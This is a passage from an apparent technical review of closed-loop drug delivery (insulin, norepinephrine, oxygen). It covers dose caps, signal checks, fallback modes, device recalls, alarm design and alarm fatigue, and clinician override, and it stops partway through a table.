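FDA uses the term "entrance criteria" for the information a device needs before it begins an automatic mode. The information can come from the user, other equipment or the device itself. For a norepinephrine loop, sensible criteria would include a clean arterial trace for the past few minutes, a known drug concentration in the syringe and a target entered by a clinician. The device can check the trace itself but has to rely on a person for the concentration, and people soon learn to tick a box without reading it if it appears before every operation.

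A controller should start from the current infusion rate, but treatment already under way is easy to overlook. If a nurse has been running norepinephrine at 8 micrograms a minute and the controller starts from zero, the patient's blood pressure collapses just as automatic control begins.

An insulin loop has a similar problem with insulin that the pump didn't deliver. Suppose a woman's glucose is 210 mg/dL, her target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 50. Twenty minutes ago she injected 2 units with a pen, which is the right dose. If she starts the loop without recording the injection, the controller will give another 2 units, and she will have twice the insulin she needs. The device should prompt the user to enter recent injections, or give no correction doses for the first few hours.

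Strict criteria tend to exclude the sickest patients. Poor blood flow in the fingers spoils the signal from a finger cuff, so a patient in shock may stay on manual control when the staff have least time for it.

### What a dose cap does and what it costs

In the earlier example of a sensor that read 170 mg/dL when the true glucose was 100, a cap of 0.5 units would have limited the expected fall to 25 mg/dL instead of 60.

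That is true only of a single dose. If the sensor keeps reading too high, the controller gives the remaining 0.7 units over the next ten minutes, and glucose still falls to 40.

A better limit applies to all the correction insulin that is still acting. To set it, a designer needs the lowest true glucose at which a false high reading is likely and the largest fall that one unit could cause. If those are 100 mg/dL and 100 mg/dL (the second might apply after hard exercise), and glucose must not go below 70:

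largest active correction = (100 − 70) / 100 = 0.3 units

This cap delays treatment for someone whose glucose really is 250. She needs 2.8 units on an ordinary day. If each 0.3 units has to wear off before the next, and that takes about four hours, the full correction takes a day and a half. A loop with such a tight cap is safe but nearly useless for treating high glucose. The loop could instead apply the cap only until a finger-prick test confirms the reading.

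Even a cap on active insulin doesn't protect someone whose sensor is wrong all night, because the controller can give more as the earlier insulin wears off. Protecting them also requires a limit on the total dose over a longer period. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe how the device keeps to the drug's labelling, including the maximum rate and the cumulative amount over time. The people most likely to need enough insulin to reach a daily limit are those with an infection, whose needs can stay high for days, and the limit would cut off their extra insulin while they were still ill.

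Limits on the rate of change slow the system's response. At the septic shock trial's limit of 20% every seven minutes, a patient who suddenly needed twice the dose would get the last of four increases at least 21 minutes after the first. That may be acceptable for weaning someone off the drug over days, but it is far too slow for a patient who starts to bleed during surgery. Increases and decreases can also have different limits. An insulin loop can safely cut delivery to zero at once and raise it slowly, but with norepinephrine a sudden large cut is dangerous, as is a sudden large increase.

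A cap on the norepinephrine rate leaves some patients with low blood pressure, but it also limits how much the drug can mask an underlying problem. In the earlier example of a slow bleed, a cap at 6 micrograms a minute would have let the pressure fall much sooner, and the alarm would have brought someone to the bedside. With a softer cap, the system keeps the drug running at 6 and prompts a clinician to examine the patient before the rate can rise by another few micrograms.

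### Checking the signal

Felippe and colleagues want the software in a blood-pressure loop to reject impossible values, ignore outliers unless they persist for a short time, and calculate a signal-quality index available to both the controller and the clinician. The software also needs reliable timestamps and an explicit rule for missing data.

Under the persistence rule, if systolic pressure suddenly reads 60 mmHg, the controller waits, say, ten seconds before acting. A flush of the arterial line will often be over by then. If the pressure really has collapsed, ten seconds is a small delay compared with the minutes norepinephrine takes to work. Readings also need timestamps, because a frozen monitor can keep sending the same plausible value, such as 118 mmHg, indefinitely.

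A controller can make limited use of a doubtful reading. An insulin loop could let such a reading reduce the dose but not increase it, since a short spell with too little insulin is usually mild. This rule doesn't work for norepinephrine, because too much or too little can do harm within minutes.

None of these checks would have caught the false glucose of 170, because that is an ordinary value. Felippe and colleagues say that waveform checks and standard line care can typically detect problems with an arterial catheter, including a transducer at the wrong height. But the waveform does little to reveal a height error, because raising the bed shifts the whole trace without changing its shape. An occasional arm cuff reading would reveal a large shift, and Felippe and colleagues see a role for the cuff as a backup.

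Strict signal checks also switch off automatic control at inconvenient times. With a finger cuff, a strict check would stop the loop during each recalibration, most often in patients on high doses of a vasopressor. A looser check would keep the loop running, but on worse data. If the cuff's signal often fails the strict check, an arterial catheter is a better solution than loosening it.

### When readings stop arriving

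Holding the last reading can have a very different effect from holding the last dose. Suppose a cable comes loose when systolic pressure is 110 mmHg and the target is 130, and the controller raises the norepinephrine rate by 0.5 micrograms per minute every minute that pressure is low. If the software keeps supplying the last reading of 110, the infusion will be 5 micrograms per minute higher after ten minutes, even if the true pressure passed 130 long ago. The loop is no longer closed, so no change in the patient can stop the increase. Felippe and colleagues warn that old values can also create false confidence in the loop's stability, since the displayed pressure looks steady.

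Holding the last dose keeps the infusion constant, but that dose may have been a brief response to a sudden drop and far too high for the next ten minutes. The average rate over the previous 15 minutes is usually safer, if the patient was stable then.

How long the device can hold a dose depends on how quickly the patient can change:

longest hold = largest tolerable error / fastest plausible change

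If glucose can move by 2 mg/dL a minute and an error of 20 mg/dL is tolerable, an insulin pump can run for at most ten minutes, or two missed readings, without new data. If systolic pressure can fall by 20 mmHg a minute during surgery and an error of 10 mmHg is tolerable, the limit for a blood-pressure loop is 30 seconds. These figures are illustrative, but they show why using an insulin pump's rule in a blood-pressure loop would be dangerous.

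For loops that rely on an arm cuff, Felippe and colleagues recommend an alarm for missed measurements, small dose steps between readings and a notice to the clinician when two consecutive measurements are unavailable. With one measurement a minute, the last good reading is two minutes old when the clinician is notified. By the formula, that is too long for a patient losing blood quickly, which fits their view that cuff-based automation belongs in lower-risk settings.

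Caps, signal checks and missing readings all make windup protection necessary in a PID controller. Besides freezing the accumulated error, engineers can use back-calculation, which reduces the error in proportion to the gap between the dose ordered and the dose delivered. If the controller orders 20 micrograms a minute and a cap allows only 12, its order drifts back towards 12. This works only if the part that applies the cap reports the dose it delivered. One drawback is that if a clinician raises the cap because the patient needs 20, the controller has to build up from about 12 again.

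### A separate monitor with a veto

A learned controller needs a check that doesn't depend on what it has learned. AbuBaha and colleagues describe a design in which the learned controller proposes an action and a supervisor, based on fixed rules or a model of the patient, blocks any action outside approved limits. The engineers who write the rules need to know only which doses are unacceptable for a patient in a given state, not how the neural network works.

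Model predictive control can build similar limits into its calculation. AbuBaha and colleagues see this as an advantage over checking doses afterwards, and it does produce better doses because the controller plans around the limit. But it relies on the controller's software being correct. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* describes a defect in Tandem insulin pumps, when paired with one type of glucose sensor, that could cause an unexpected automatic correction dose and therefore low glucose. A cap written into the same faulty program may also fail. A separate program that independently calculates the largest defensible dose is more likely to block the mistake, so it is worth having limits in both places.

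A system that vetoes a dose needs a rule for what to give instead. Suppose a neural network proposes 30 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute and the limit is 12. Giving 12 assumes that the patient needs more of the drug and that the network was wrong only about how much. If the network has malfunctioned, the patient may need less. A simple PID controller running alongside the network can supply a rate that doesn't depend on the rejected proposal. After several vetoes in a few minutes, the device should stop using the network altogether.

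The monitor can't correct a false reading if it relies on the same sensor. It also can't catch a network whose doses are always slightly wrong but within the limits. Tighter limits catch more of these errors but also block more good doses.

The best evidence that strict limits can help patients comes from implanted defibrillators. *MADIT-RIT*, a trial of 1,500 patients described by AbuBaha and colleagues, compared conventional settings with two stricter ones. Under one, the device treated only faster heart rhythms, and under the other it waited longer before treating. About 4% of patients with the stricter settings received treatment for a rhythm that didn't need it, compared with 20% of those with conventional settings. The risk of death with the higher heart-rate threshold was also less than half that with conventional settings (hazard ratio 0.45).

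*ADVANCE III* compared two rules for triggering a defibrillator in 1,902 patients. The standard rule required 18 of the last 24 heartbeat intervals to be too short, and the stricter rule required 30 of 40. The stricter rule reduced unnecessary shocks from 11.6 to 5.1 per 100 patient-years, with no increase in fainting or deaths.

The lesson for AI-controlled loops is less direct than AbuBaha and colleagues claim. Neither trial tested a learned controller, and a shock is an unusual treatment because an unnecessary one does harm at once, while many fast rhythms stop by themselves. Low blood pressure from bleeding, by contrast, doesn't usually correct itself while a controller waits for more evidence. The trials do show that a faster response isn't automatically safer, and that researchers can test a limit on what a device may do in patients, just as they would test a drug.

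### Abstaining when the model is uncertain

A learned controller can also abstain from acting. One method is to train several networks on the same task and compare their outputs. The device acts if four of them output 6 micrograms a minute and the fifth outputs 6.5, but abstains if they range from 2 to 15. Another method is to measure how far the patient's readings lie from anything in the training data. In the scheme AbuBaha and colleagues describe, the supervisory layer determines when the algorithm may act and when it must defer to a clinician.

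Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. They may agree closely on a bad dose for an unfamiliar patient, so abstention can't replace caps or the monitor.

A controller that abstains when it is uncertain takes up the clinician's attention. If a learned controller replaced Rinehart's and abstained from 1% of adjustments, the anaesthetist would have to make about 12 decisions in four hours, which is manageable. At 10%, she would have to make one about every two minutes. Abstentions would probably also cluster when the patient is bleeding or reacting to a drug, because those states are the rarest in the training data. It is better for the device to switch to a simple controller first and call the anaesthetist only if the uncertainty lasts. For a patient at home overnight, the simple controller may be the only fallback.

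### Choosing the fallback

The FDA defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. The device can stop the treatment, hold the last safe rate, go to a preset rate or hand over to a person. Handing over is never enough alone, because the dose still has to be set, even if to zero, until that person takes manual control.

The choice of fallback depends first on what happens to the patient if delivery stops. The table gives rough judgements for typical patients whose sensor has failed while the pump or gas valve still works.

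| Treatment | If delivery stops | Reasonable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid for pain after surgery | Pain returns | Stop and call a nurse |
| Norepinephrine in theatre | Blood pressure can collapse within minutes | Hold a recent steady rate and hand over to the anaesthetist |
| Propofol during surgery | The patient may wake | Hold a recent steady rate and hand over to the anaesthetist |
| Extra oxygen for a newborn | Saturation can fall within a minute or so | Hold a recent steady level and call a nurse |
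| Insulin in type 1 diabetes | Little happens at first, but it becomes dangerous over several hours | Go to the wearer's preset rate |

Stopping an opioid is a safe fallback because the drug's main danger is that the patient stops breathing, and any pain that results gives staff time to respond. Stopping is not a safe fallback for norepinephrine, because the drug is keeping the patient's blood pressure up.

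A safe fallback is harder to choose for insulin. If glucose is 75 mg/dL and falling when the sensor fails, suspending delivery for about half an hour is the right response. But a suspension that lasts all night can make the wearer seriously ill, because insulin pumps normally deliver only fast-acting insulin and the body has no long-acting reserve. The suspension therefore needs a time limit, after which the pump returns to the preset rate.

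Some pumps already have a preset rate to return to. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi System with Control-IQ+ Technology*, the Control-IQ+ dosing software increases, decreases and suspends background insulin based on sensor readings and predicted glucose. In a correction that covered 85 units, users had to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately but could keep using the pump. According to FDA's record, the pump would then deliver insulin from the user's programmed profile without adjusting it. If the loop has made all the adjustments for a year, the preset rate may be well above or below what the user now needs, so a clinician should review it regularly even if the pump rarely uses it.

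The choice of fallback also depends on which part has failed. A preset rate doesn't help if the pump is broken, and the patient then needs a second pump or an injection. If the pump loses power, delivery stops whichever fallback was chosen. FDA's record of a 2024 correction describes a phone app for Tandem pumps that repeatedly crashed and restarted. The extra Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. Designers therefore have to plan for a complete stop as well as for their preferred fallback.

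### The Tandem Mobi recall

In November 2026 FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps because a safety check could detect an occlusion, or blockage, when insulin was flowing normally. The pump then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed treatment, according to Newsroom America's account of the FDA announcement. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault.

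Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026) lists the recall as Class I, FDA's most serious class. Tandem asked customers to stop using the affected pumps and sent new instructions to users of all its other Mobi pumps. There were more injuries than in any of the four recalls described earlier. Injury counts also depend on how many people used each device and how many reported a problem, so the higher number doesn't show that the Mobi is the most dangerous of these devices.

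Suspending insulin delivery makes sense when the blockage is real, because little or no insulin is reaching the body anyway and continued pumping can build up pressure that later releases several doses at once. But a false alarm cuts off insulin that was arriving normally. Suppose someone needs 0.8 units an hour to keep glucose steady, and each unit lowers it by 50 mg/dL. Without insulin, their glucose rises by about 40 mg/dL an hour. If it is 120 mg/dL when the pump stops and they sleep through the alarm for five hours, they wake at about 320 mg/dL.

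Even rare errors add up when a pump repeats a check all day. If a pump checked for blockages every five minutes and one check in 10,000 gave a false result (both figures are invented), it would wrongly suspend delivery about once every 35 days. Among 10,000 users, that would happen 288 times a day, sometimes while the user was asleep.

A pump could instead wait a few minutes, try a very small dose and resume delivery by itself if the insulin flowed. If the blockage were real, the pump would stop again, and the test dose would add little pressure. The alarm would still sound the first time, but the wearer's insulin would no longer depend on her hearing it. A partial blockage could let the test dose through, so the pump would need to limit how often it retried and check whether glucose rose despite the insulin it recorded as delivered.

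FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* concerns an earlier recall of Tandem's Mobi pump, classified in November 2025, over a false fault that stopped insulin. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0427-2026* attributes the recall to software that could wrongly report a failure of the vibration motor, which lets the wearer feel alerts. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports more than 17,700 affected devices, with four serious injuries and no deaths by early November 2025. A software update corrected the fault.

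Another model, the t:slim X2, had a real fault in its speaker. AdaptHealth's *Tandem Urgent medical device Correction* (2025) explains that the software measures the current through the speaker and registers a malfunction when the current falls outside a set range. These malfunctions, which stopped insulin delivery, were more frequent than usual in pumps with a wiring problem.

In both of these cases, the suspect part played no role in delivering insulin. It would usually be safer for the pump to keep delivering insulin at the preset rate than to stop, and to warn the wearer through whatever still works, such as the phone app or, if the speaker has failed, the vibration motor. A pump that can't sound an alarm could fail later without the wearer knowing, which is a reason to stop it, but stopping makes an interruption of insulin certain when it was only possible. According to FDA, Tandem's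 planned software update for the t:slim X2 included earlier detection of speaker failure and persistent vibration alerts.

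## Alerting the user

Most limits and fallbacks give a person time to act. A pump that returns to its preset rate after a sensor failure can keep the wearer safe for some hours, but someone still has to find out that the sensor has failed and replace it.

### What the user needs to know

The FDA recommends that a closed-loop device show its current and past states, and how much treatment it is giving and has given. An anaesthetist using a norepinephrine loop should be able to see at a glance whether automatic control is on, what the target is and how fast the pump is running.

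A graph of the infusion rate belongs next to the graph of blood pressure, because a rate of 12 micrograms a minute means little by itself. If the rate has been 12 since the morning, the patient is probably stable. If it was 3 two hours ago, the loop may be masking a bleed. The graph would also show oscillation.

The system should also warn the user when it is approaching a limit. A fixed threshold, such as 90% of the maximum rate, works badly for this. A patient who needs a steady 11 micrograms a minute, with a maximum of 12, would trigger the warning all day. The time left is more useful:

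time to limit = (maximum rate − current rate) / rate of increase

If the pump is running at 9 and rising by 0.5 every minute, it will reach its cap of 12 in six minutes. That gives an anaesthetist in the room time to look for bleeding or decide to raise the cap. A ward nurse who takes ten minutes to arrive would need an earlier warning.

The FDA wants a separate notice when a device has run at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target. How long to wait depends on the drug. Norepinephrine starts to raise blood pressure within a minute or two, but a new infusion rate takes about five minutes to have its full effect, so an alert after one minute at the maximum would come before clinicians could tell whether the dose was enough. Six or seven minutes is more sensible, as long as the ordinary low-pressure alarm sounds without that delay. An insulin loop might reasonably wait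 an hour or two.

When the device changes mode, the user needs to know the new mode, the reason for the change and what to do. FDA's example is a drug pump that loses its sensor and continues at a predetermined rate. To take over safely, the user needs to know how much drug has already been given, the recent vital signs, why the pump switched and how to fix the problem. For norepinephrine, a useful message would be "Automatic control off since 14:06. Arterial signal lost. Rate fixed at 7. Check the line and adjust by hand." The message "Sensor error" leaves out almost all of that, including that the pump has stopped responding to the patient.

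The order of the instructions matters too. The speaker fault in the t:slim X2 stops insulin delivery and triggers a "Malfunction 16" alert. FDA lists four steps to take after the alert: silence the alarm, contact Tandem for a replacement pump, switch to backup insulin, and check blood sugar regularly. For someone woken by the alarm at night, switching to backup insulin should come before calling Tandem.

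An insulin alert should also show what the controller has already done. Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes at a Los Angeles health system. About a third of those using automated insulin delivery said they often or always overcorrected low glucose in response to alerts, compared with 26% of those who used only a glucose sensor. One possible reason is that the controller has usually cut the insulin before the low-glucose alert sounds, so a snack that would be right with a conventional pump is too much. The survey can't confirm this, but a message such as "insulin suspended 20 minutes ago" would help the wearer decide how much to eat.

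### Why silence is riskier in a closed loop

When a closed-loop system fails to alert anyone, the dose can keep changing, or the treatment may already have stopped. A missed alert from decision support software may mean the patient doesn't get a treatment they needed, but the current dose stays where a person set it. Someone lying in bed at night can't tell whether their silent insulin pump is working properly, has left automatic mode, or has stopped delivering insulin and has a broken speaker.

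An alert that appears only after a fault depends on the faulty device to produce it. A partial remedy is a signal that stays on while all is well and disappears when something goes wrong, such as a green light that the device has to keep renewing. In Asian HHM's *Closing the Loop on Perioperative Safety*, Daniel Cole, president of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, calls for "unmistakable visual confirmation of system status" and alarms that are always visible, even though he is enthusiastic about closed-loop anaesthesia.

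A warning light helps only if someone is looking at it. At home, the pump and the phone can exchange a signal every few minutes, and each can sound an alarm if the other stops responding. However, the alarm will also go off if the user leaves the phone out of range, for example in the kitchen.

### Alarm priorities

FDA recommends that manufacturers follow IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms in medical electrical equipment, or an equivalent method. Under the standard, any alert that the manufacturer relies on to control a risk is part of the alarm system and needs evaluation as such, even if the manufacturer calls it a "notification".

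The standard sets an alarm's priority by how badly and how soon the patient could be harmed if nobody responds. Harm is "immediate" if it can develop before a person would usually have time to correct the problem, "prompt" if there is usually enough time, and "delayed" if there is more than enough.

| Possible result if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
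| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

A high-priority alarm has a flashing red light and a burst of ten tones, and a medium-priority alarm has a flashing yellow light and three tones. A low-priority alarm has a steady cyan or yellow light and either one or two tones or no sound. Staff who know these signals can judge an alarm's urgency from across a room.

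A stopped norepinephrine pump is high priority because blood pressure can collapse within minutes. A stopped insulin pump is harder to classify. It can kill, but only after many hours, so the table gives it medium priority. But the three tones of a medium-priority alarm may not wake a sleeping adult. Medium priority is right at midnight, but by five in the morning the user may already be ill, so the alarm's priority should rise with the time since the last insulin.

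How the definitions apply also depends on who is nearby. Ten minutes is plenty of time to correct a falling oxygen level if a nurse is at the bedside, but not if the only nurse is busy with another patient. A manufacturer who classifies an alarm for intensive care should therefore recheck its priority before selling the device for use on wards.

### Who hears the alarm, and what happens if nobody answers

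In theatre, the anaesthetist can hear the device's alarm, but it is hard to tell which of several machines is sounding while the surgeon is asking for the table to be raised. A message on the main patient monitor, next to the blood pressure, is easier to find than one on a pump at the back of a stack.

On a ward, a bedside alarm may reach only the patient, who often can't do anything about it. It needs to go to the responsible nurse's handset, with the bed number and the problem, so that the nurse can decide whether to leave their current patient. The assignment list also has to be up to date. If it still names a nurse who has gone home, the alarm will go to a handset that no one is carrying.

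At home, the alarm goes first to the wearer, who may be asleep or too confused by low glucose to respond. A partner or parent can also receive it on their own phone. For someone who lives alone, an alarm to a relative across town helps only if that relative has a key or is willing to call an ambulance.

Escalation means making an alarm more urgent, or sending it to more people, when nobody responds. The time available depends on how long the patient can wait and how long the correction takes:

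time for escalation = time until harm − time to arrive and correct the problem

Suppose a ward patient can safely tolerate a fault in the oxygen supply for six minutes, and a nurse needs two minutes to reach the bed and fix it. That leaves four minutes to find a nurse. The system could call the assigned nurse at once, a second nurse after one minute and all staff on the ward after two. If it waited five minutes to call the second nurse, that nurse could not fix the fault in time. For an insulin pump that has stopped, the calls can be much further apart.

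Pressing "silence" should only pause the escalation. A nurse may silence an alarm to think and then be called away, and a sleeping user may press the button and not remember it in the morning. If the insulin is still off ten minutes later, the alarm should return and go to the next person on the list. When there is almost no time to escalate, even a short contact list takes too long, and the device needs a fallback that is safe if nobody responds.

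### How many alarms are real

Suppose a closed-loop device has one real fault every 1,000 hours and detects 99% of faults. It also gives one false alarm every 100 hours. In 1,000 hours, it will give 0.99 real alarms and 10 false ones:

share of alarms that are real = 0.99 / (0.99 + 10) = 9%

Even when a device almost never misses a fault, ten out of eleven of its alarms can be false. If false alarms became ten times rarer, falling to one per 1,000 hours, half of all alarms would be real. Better detection alone would barely raise this share, because false alarms would still far outnumber real ones.

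| Device | Real alarms per 1,000 hours | False alarms per 1,000 hours | Share real | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.99 | 10 | 9% | 1 in 100 |
| Better detection (99.9%) | 0.999 | 10 | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tenfold fewer false alarms | 0.99 | 1 | 50% | 1 in 100 |
| Tenfold fewer false alarms, but worse detection (90%) | 0.90 | 1 | 47% | 1 in 10 |
| Tenfold fewer faults, same alarm | 0.099 | 10 | 1% | 1 in 100 |

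The last row is awkward for manufacturers. Making a pump more reliable without improving its alarm makes the alarm less believable.

Someone who wears the first device all year will have about 88 false alarms and 9 real ones. If they sleep eight hours a night, roughly 29 of the false alarms will come while they are asleep. If false alarms are reduced tenfold, they will wake the wearer about three times a year.

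A stricter rule for triggering alarms reduces false alarms but usually misses more real faults. The device in the fourth row of the table misses ten times as many faults as the first, but it could still be the better device. If people respond in time to 70% of the first device's alarms, they deal with 69% of its faults (0.99 × 0.70). The stricter device does as well if they respond in time to 77% of its alarms (0.90 × 0.77). That response rate is only a tenth higher, which seems a modest increase to expect when half the alarms are real instead of one in eleven. The calculation assumes that nobody notices a fault without an alarm, and that the missed faults are no worse than the others.

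These figures are for a single alarm. A device with ten alarms, each sounding falsely once per 100 hours, will give a false alarm about every ten hours. This can easily happen when engineers each choose a cautious threshold for their own part of the device.

### Measured alarm burdens and response times

Alarms are far more frequent in hospitals than in the example. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day in five intensive care units. Of the more than 12,000 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false.

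Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2017). Fewer than 1% of the alarms needed any action, and the median response took about ten minutes. For alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm, it took about one minute, so the nurses could evidently tell which alarms mattered. But ten minutes is far too slow for a stopped norepinephrine pump, so a ward system should not depend on a quick response to an ordinary alarm.

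A closed loop may reduce some patient-monitor alarms by keeping the patient in range. In Sandal and colleagues' trial of oxygen control in children, the median number of alarms was 0.5 an hour with manual control and zero with the loop. But a loop can mask failing lungs by giving more oxygen, so it needs an alert for rising oxygen delivery to replace the saturation alarms it removes.

At home, more automation seems to mean more alarms. In the survey by Everett and colleagues, 49% of people using automated insulin delivery had alarms several times a day, compared with 32% of those with only a sensor. A pump has its own alarms, for blocked tubing or an empty reservoir, in addition to the sensor's. People using automated delivery were also more likely to say they often or always ignored alarms (36% compared with 20%). The difference remained after adjustment for age, sex and years with diabetes.

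Only 18% of those invited answered the survey, and people annoyed by their alarms may have been more likely to reply. People who choose a closed loop may also differ from those who don't. The survey therefore can't show that automation caused the extra alarms or that ignoring them harmed anyone. Many automated insulin users apparently find the alarms useful as well as annoying, since 60% rated them often or always helpful.

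Parents also get tired of alarms. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review of research on children, cites an anonymous survey in which about a quarter of parents and caregivers admitted not responding when the sensor's alarms went off repeatedly. The review also describes patients who switched off their high-glucose alarms to avoid the constant alerts. If manufacturers set alarms for everything, users may end up ignoring or switching off all of them.

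### A closed loop that many people stopped using

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G was the first hybrid closed-loop insulin system to reach the market. Its main study lasted three months and had no control group. Time in the target glucose range rose from 60% to 67% in adolescents and from 69% to 74% in adults, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems*.

*Closed-loop systems*, a review of users' experiences, reports that in everyday life 33% of adults had stopped using automated insulin delivery within 12 months, and 30% of children within six. The main reasons included sensor error alerts, too many alarms, and the work of calibrations and finger-prick tests. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* adds that in some groups, mostly younger people, average use of the automatic mode had fallen to 50% by six months. Cost, supply problems and discomfort from wearing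 the devices also played a part.

Many of the complaints arose because the system needed regular finger-prick readings to calibrate its sensor. When it didn't get one, it alerted the user and could eventually leave automatic mode. A gentler alert sound wouldn't have helped much, because the user would still have had to get up and prick a finger.

Medtronic's next system, later sold as the 780G, reduced the problem without removing it. In the FLAIR trial, which compared it with the 670G in adolescents and young adults, the newer system gave fewer alerts and kept glucose in range for longer. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, the system's main trial, participants spent more than 94% of the time in closed loop and left it an average of 1.2 times a week. About a quarter of those exits were overnight, or roughly one every three weeks for each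 person. Trial participants get more support than ordinary users, so these figures are probably better than those in ordinary use.

Earlier reminders could also prevent some exits. Of the 1.2 exits a week, 0.3 came from a missing calibration and 0.2 from an expired sensor, and the pump can predict both hours ahead. If a sensor will expire at three in the morning, a reminder at ten the evening before gives the wearer time to change it without anyone having to wake up.

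### Phones that silence glucose alerts

Many insulin and glucose devices deliver alerts through the owner's phone, which has settings that the device's manufacturer doesn't control. FDA (2025) warned about this on 5 February, after reports that users of glucose sensors, insulin pumps and automated insulin systems had not received or had not heard alerts. FDA said in its press release that these users believed they had set the alerts up correctly, and that missed alerts may have contributed to serious harm and death in some cases, but it didn't say how many.

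Wearers can miss alerts for ordinary reasons. A "do not disturb" mode can block an alert, and the wearer may have turned it on weeks earlier for a meeting or a film. The phone can also stop an app's alerts by putting the app into "deep sleep" after a period without use. Connecting wireless earphones or a car's audio system can change the alert volume or stop the alert, as can an operating system update that the app doesn't support.

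FDA advises users to check their alert settings at least once a month and after any new accessory or update. Monthly checks help, but if a setting goes wrong at a random time between them, the phone will have been silent for about two weeks on average before the owner finds out. FDA also advises turning off automatic operating system updates until the manufacturer confirms that the app is compatible. This also delays security fixes, which is a concern for a phone connected to an insulin pump.

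Telecinco's *Sanidad alerta de un fallo en una aplicación de diabetes* (2026) reports a fault in Medtronic's MiniMed Go app, which works with a glucose sensor and a smart insulin pen. When one setting was off, alerts for a missed dose or high glucose might not appear at night. Users had to install a newer version of the app to fix this. The system wasn't a closed loop, but a closed-loop app could have the same kind of fault.

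A backup alarm helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main one. ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) links the t:slim X2 speaker problem to 700 reported adverse events and 59 injuries. During that problem, the FDA told people with Dexcom sensors to use the sensor's phone app as a secondary source of alerts. This advice is reasonable if the phone isn't on "do not disturb". In a safer design, the pump sends the alert to the phone first. If the wearer doesn't acknowledge it within a minute or two, the pump sounds its own alarm, whatever the phone's settings.

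### More alerts or fewer

Every false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next real one, and alarms helped drive people away from the 670G, even though it was improving their glucose. These effects mean that the best argument for adding alerts, that missed alerts may have killed people while an unnecessary alarm at worst disturbs a night's sleep, doesn't settle the question.

A sensible rule is to sound an alarm only when the user should do something now, and to put everything else on the display. Anyone proposing an alarm would have to specify what the user should do and by when. "Pump at maximum and pressure still low" justifies an alarm because the anaesthetist has to look for the cause, whereas "Dose increased by 2%" requires no action and belongs on the graph.

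The hardest case is deciding whether to alert the user when the system leaves automatic mode. In the operating theatre, this should always trigger an alarm, to prevent mode confusion. At home overnight, the need for an alarm depends on what still works. If the pump has returned to a suitable preset rate and the glucose sensor is still running, the wearer can sleep, because the sensor's own alarm will wake her if her glucose goes too low or too high. If the sensor has failed and her glucose was falling, the system should wake her.

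No trial described here has compared two sets of alarms on the same closed loop. FLAIR compared whole systems, which also differed in how they dosed insulin. The preference for fewer, better alarms therefore depends mainly on the arithmetic and on studies of ordinary monitors and glucose sensors. A simple trial could test it directly by giving half the users of one insulin system the full set of alarms and the other half only those that require action, then comparing time in range, severe lows and how many people still use the loop after a year.

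## Building an override that is fast and lasting

When an alarm brings someone to the bedside, what they can do depends on the controls there. An override is any action a person takes to stop, replace or limit what the automatic system is doing. It fails if it takes effect too late, or if it ends while the person still thinks it is working.

In his article for Asian HHM, Daniel Cole asks for manual override that is instant and unambiguous, and warns that any delay between recognising a problem and intervening puts the patient at risk. A manufacturer can make the button respond instantly, but the person still needs time to reach it and the drug still needs time to take effect.

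### What a person may override

Suppose a closed-loop system keeps raising a patient's norepinephrine dose and the anaesthetist thinks the increases are wrong. She could reject one increase, change the target, set the rate by hand or switch the device off.

| Override | What she does | What continues | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dose | Cancels the latest increase | Automatic control, with the same readings and target | The controller orders the increase again at its next calculation |
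| Target | Lowers it from 130 to 115 mmHg | Automatic control, towards the new target | If the reading is false, the new pressure is wrong too |
| Mode | Switches to manual and sets a rate | The pump, at her rate | Nobody adjusts the dose unless she does |
| Whole device | Turns it off | Nothing | Blood pressure can collapse |

The right choice depends on what the clinician disagrees with. If the surgeon wants a lower pressure for 20 minutes, the clinician should change the target, because nothing is wrong with the loop. If she suspects a fault in the catheter, she needs manual mode. Turning the device off makes sense if the pump itself is out of control and she has another one ready. Rejecting a single dose makes sense when the reason is a one-off, as when an insulin user declines a correction because she is about to go for a run.

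Some people try to override a loop by treating the patient themselves, without changing the controller's settings. An anaesthetist who wants a higher blood pressure may inject ephedrine and leave automatic control on. The pressure rises above the target, the controller cuts the norepinephrine to bring it back down, and the patient ends up at the old pressure on a different mix of drugs.

In an emergency, people reach for the biggest button, so it should do whatever is safest for that treatment. On an opioid pump, it should stop the drug. On a norepinephrine pump, it should turn off automatic control but keep the drug running at a rate the anaesthetist can change at once. The label should describe the result ("Manual: pump keeps running"), because "Stop" could mean stopping either the automation or the drug.

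### How fast an override has to be

Takeover time runs from the start of a problem until a person's corrective action takes effect in the patient:

takeover time = time to notice + time to reach the device + time to understand + time to act + time for the action to work

An override can protect the patient only if this total is shorter than the time the problem takes to do harm.

Suppose a fault makes a controller cut norepinephrine too far. The catheter is accurate, so the monitor shows the blood pressure falling, and the patient can tolerate ten minutes of low pressure.

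| Step | Anaesthetist in theatre | Nurse elsewhere on a ward |
|---|---|---|
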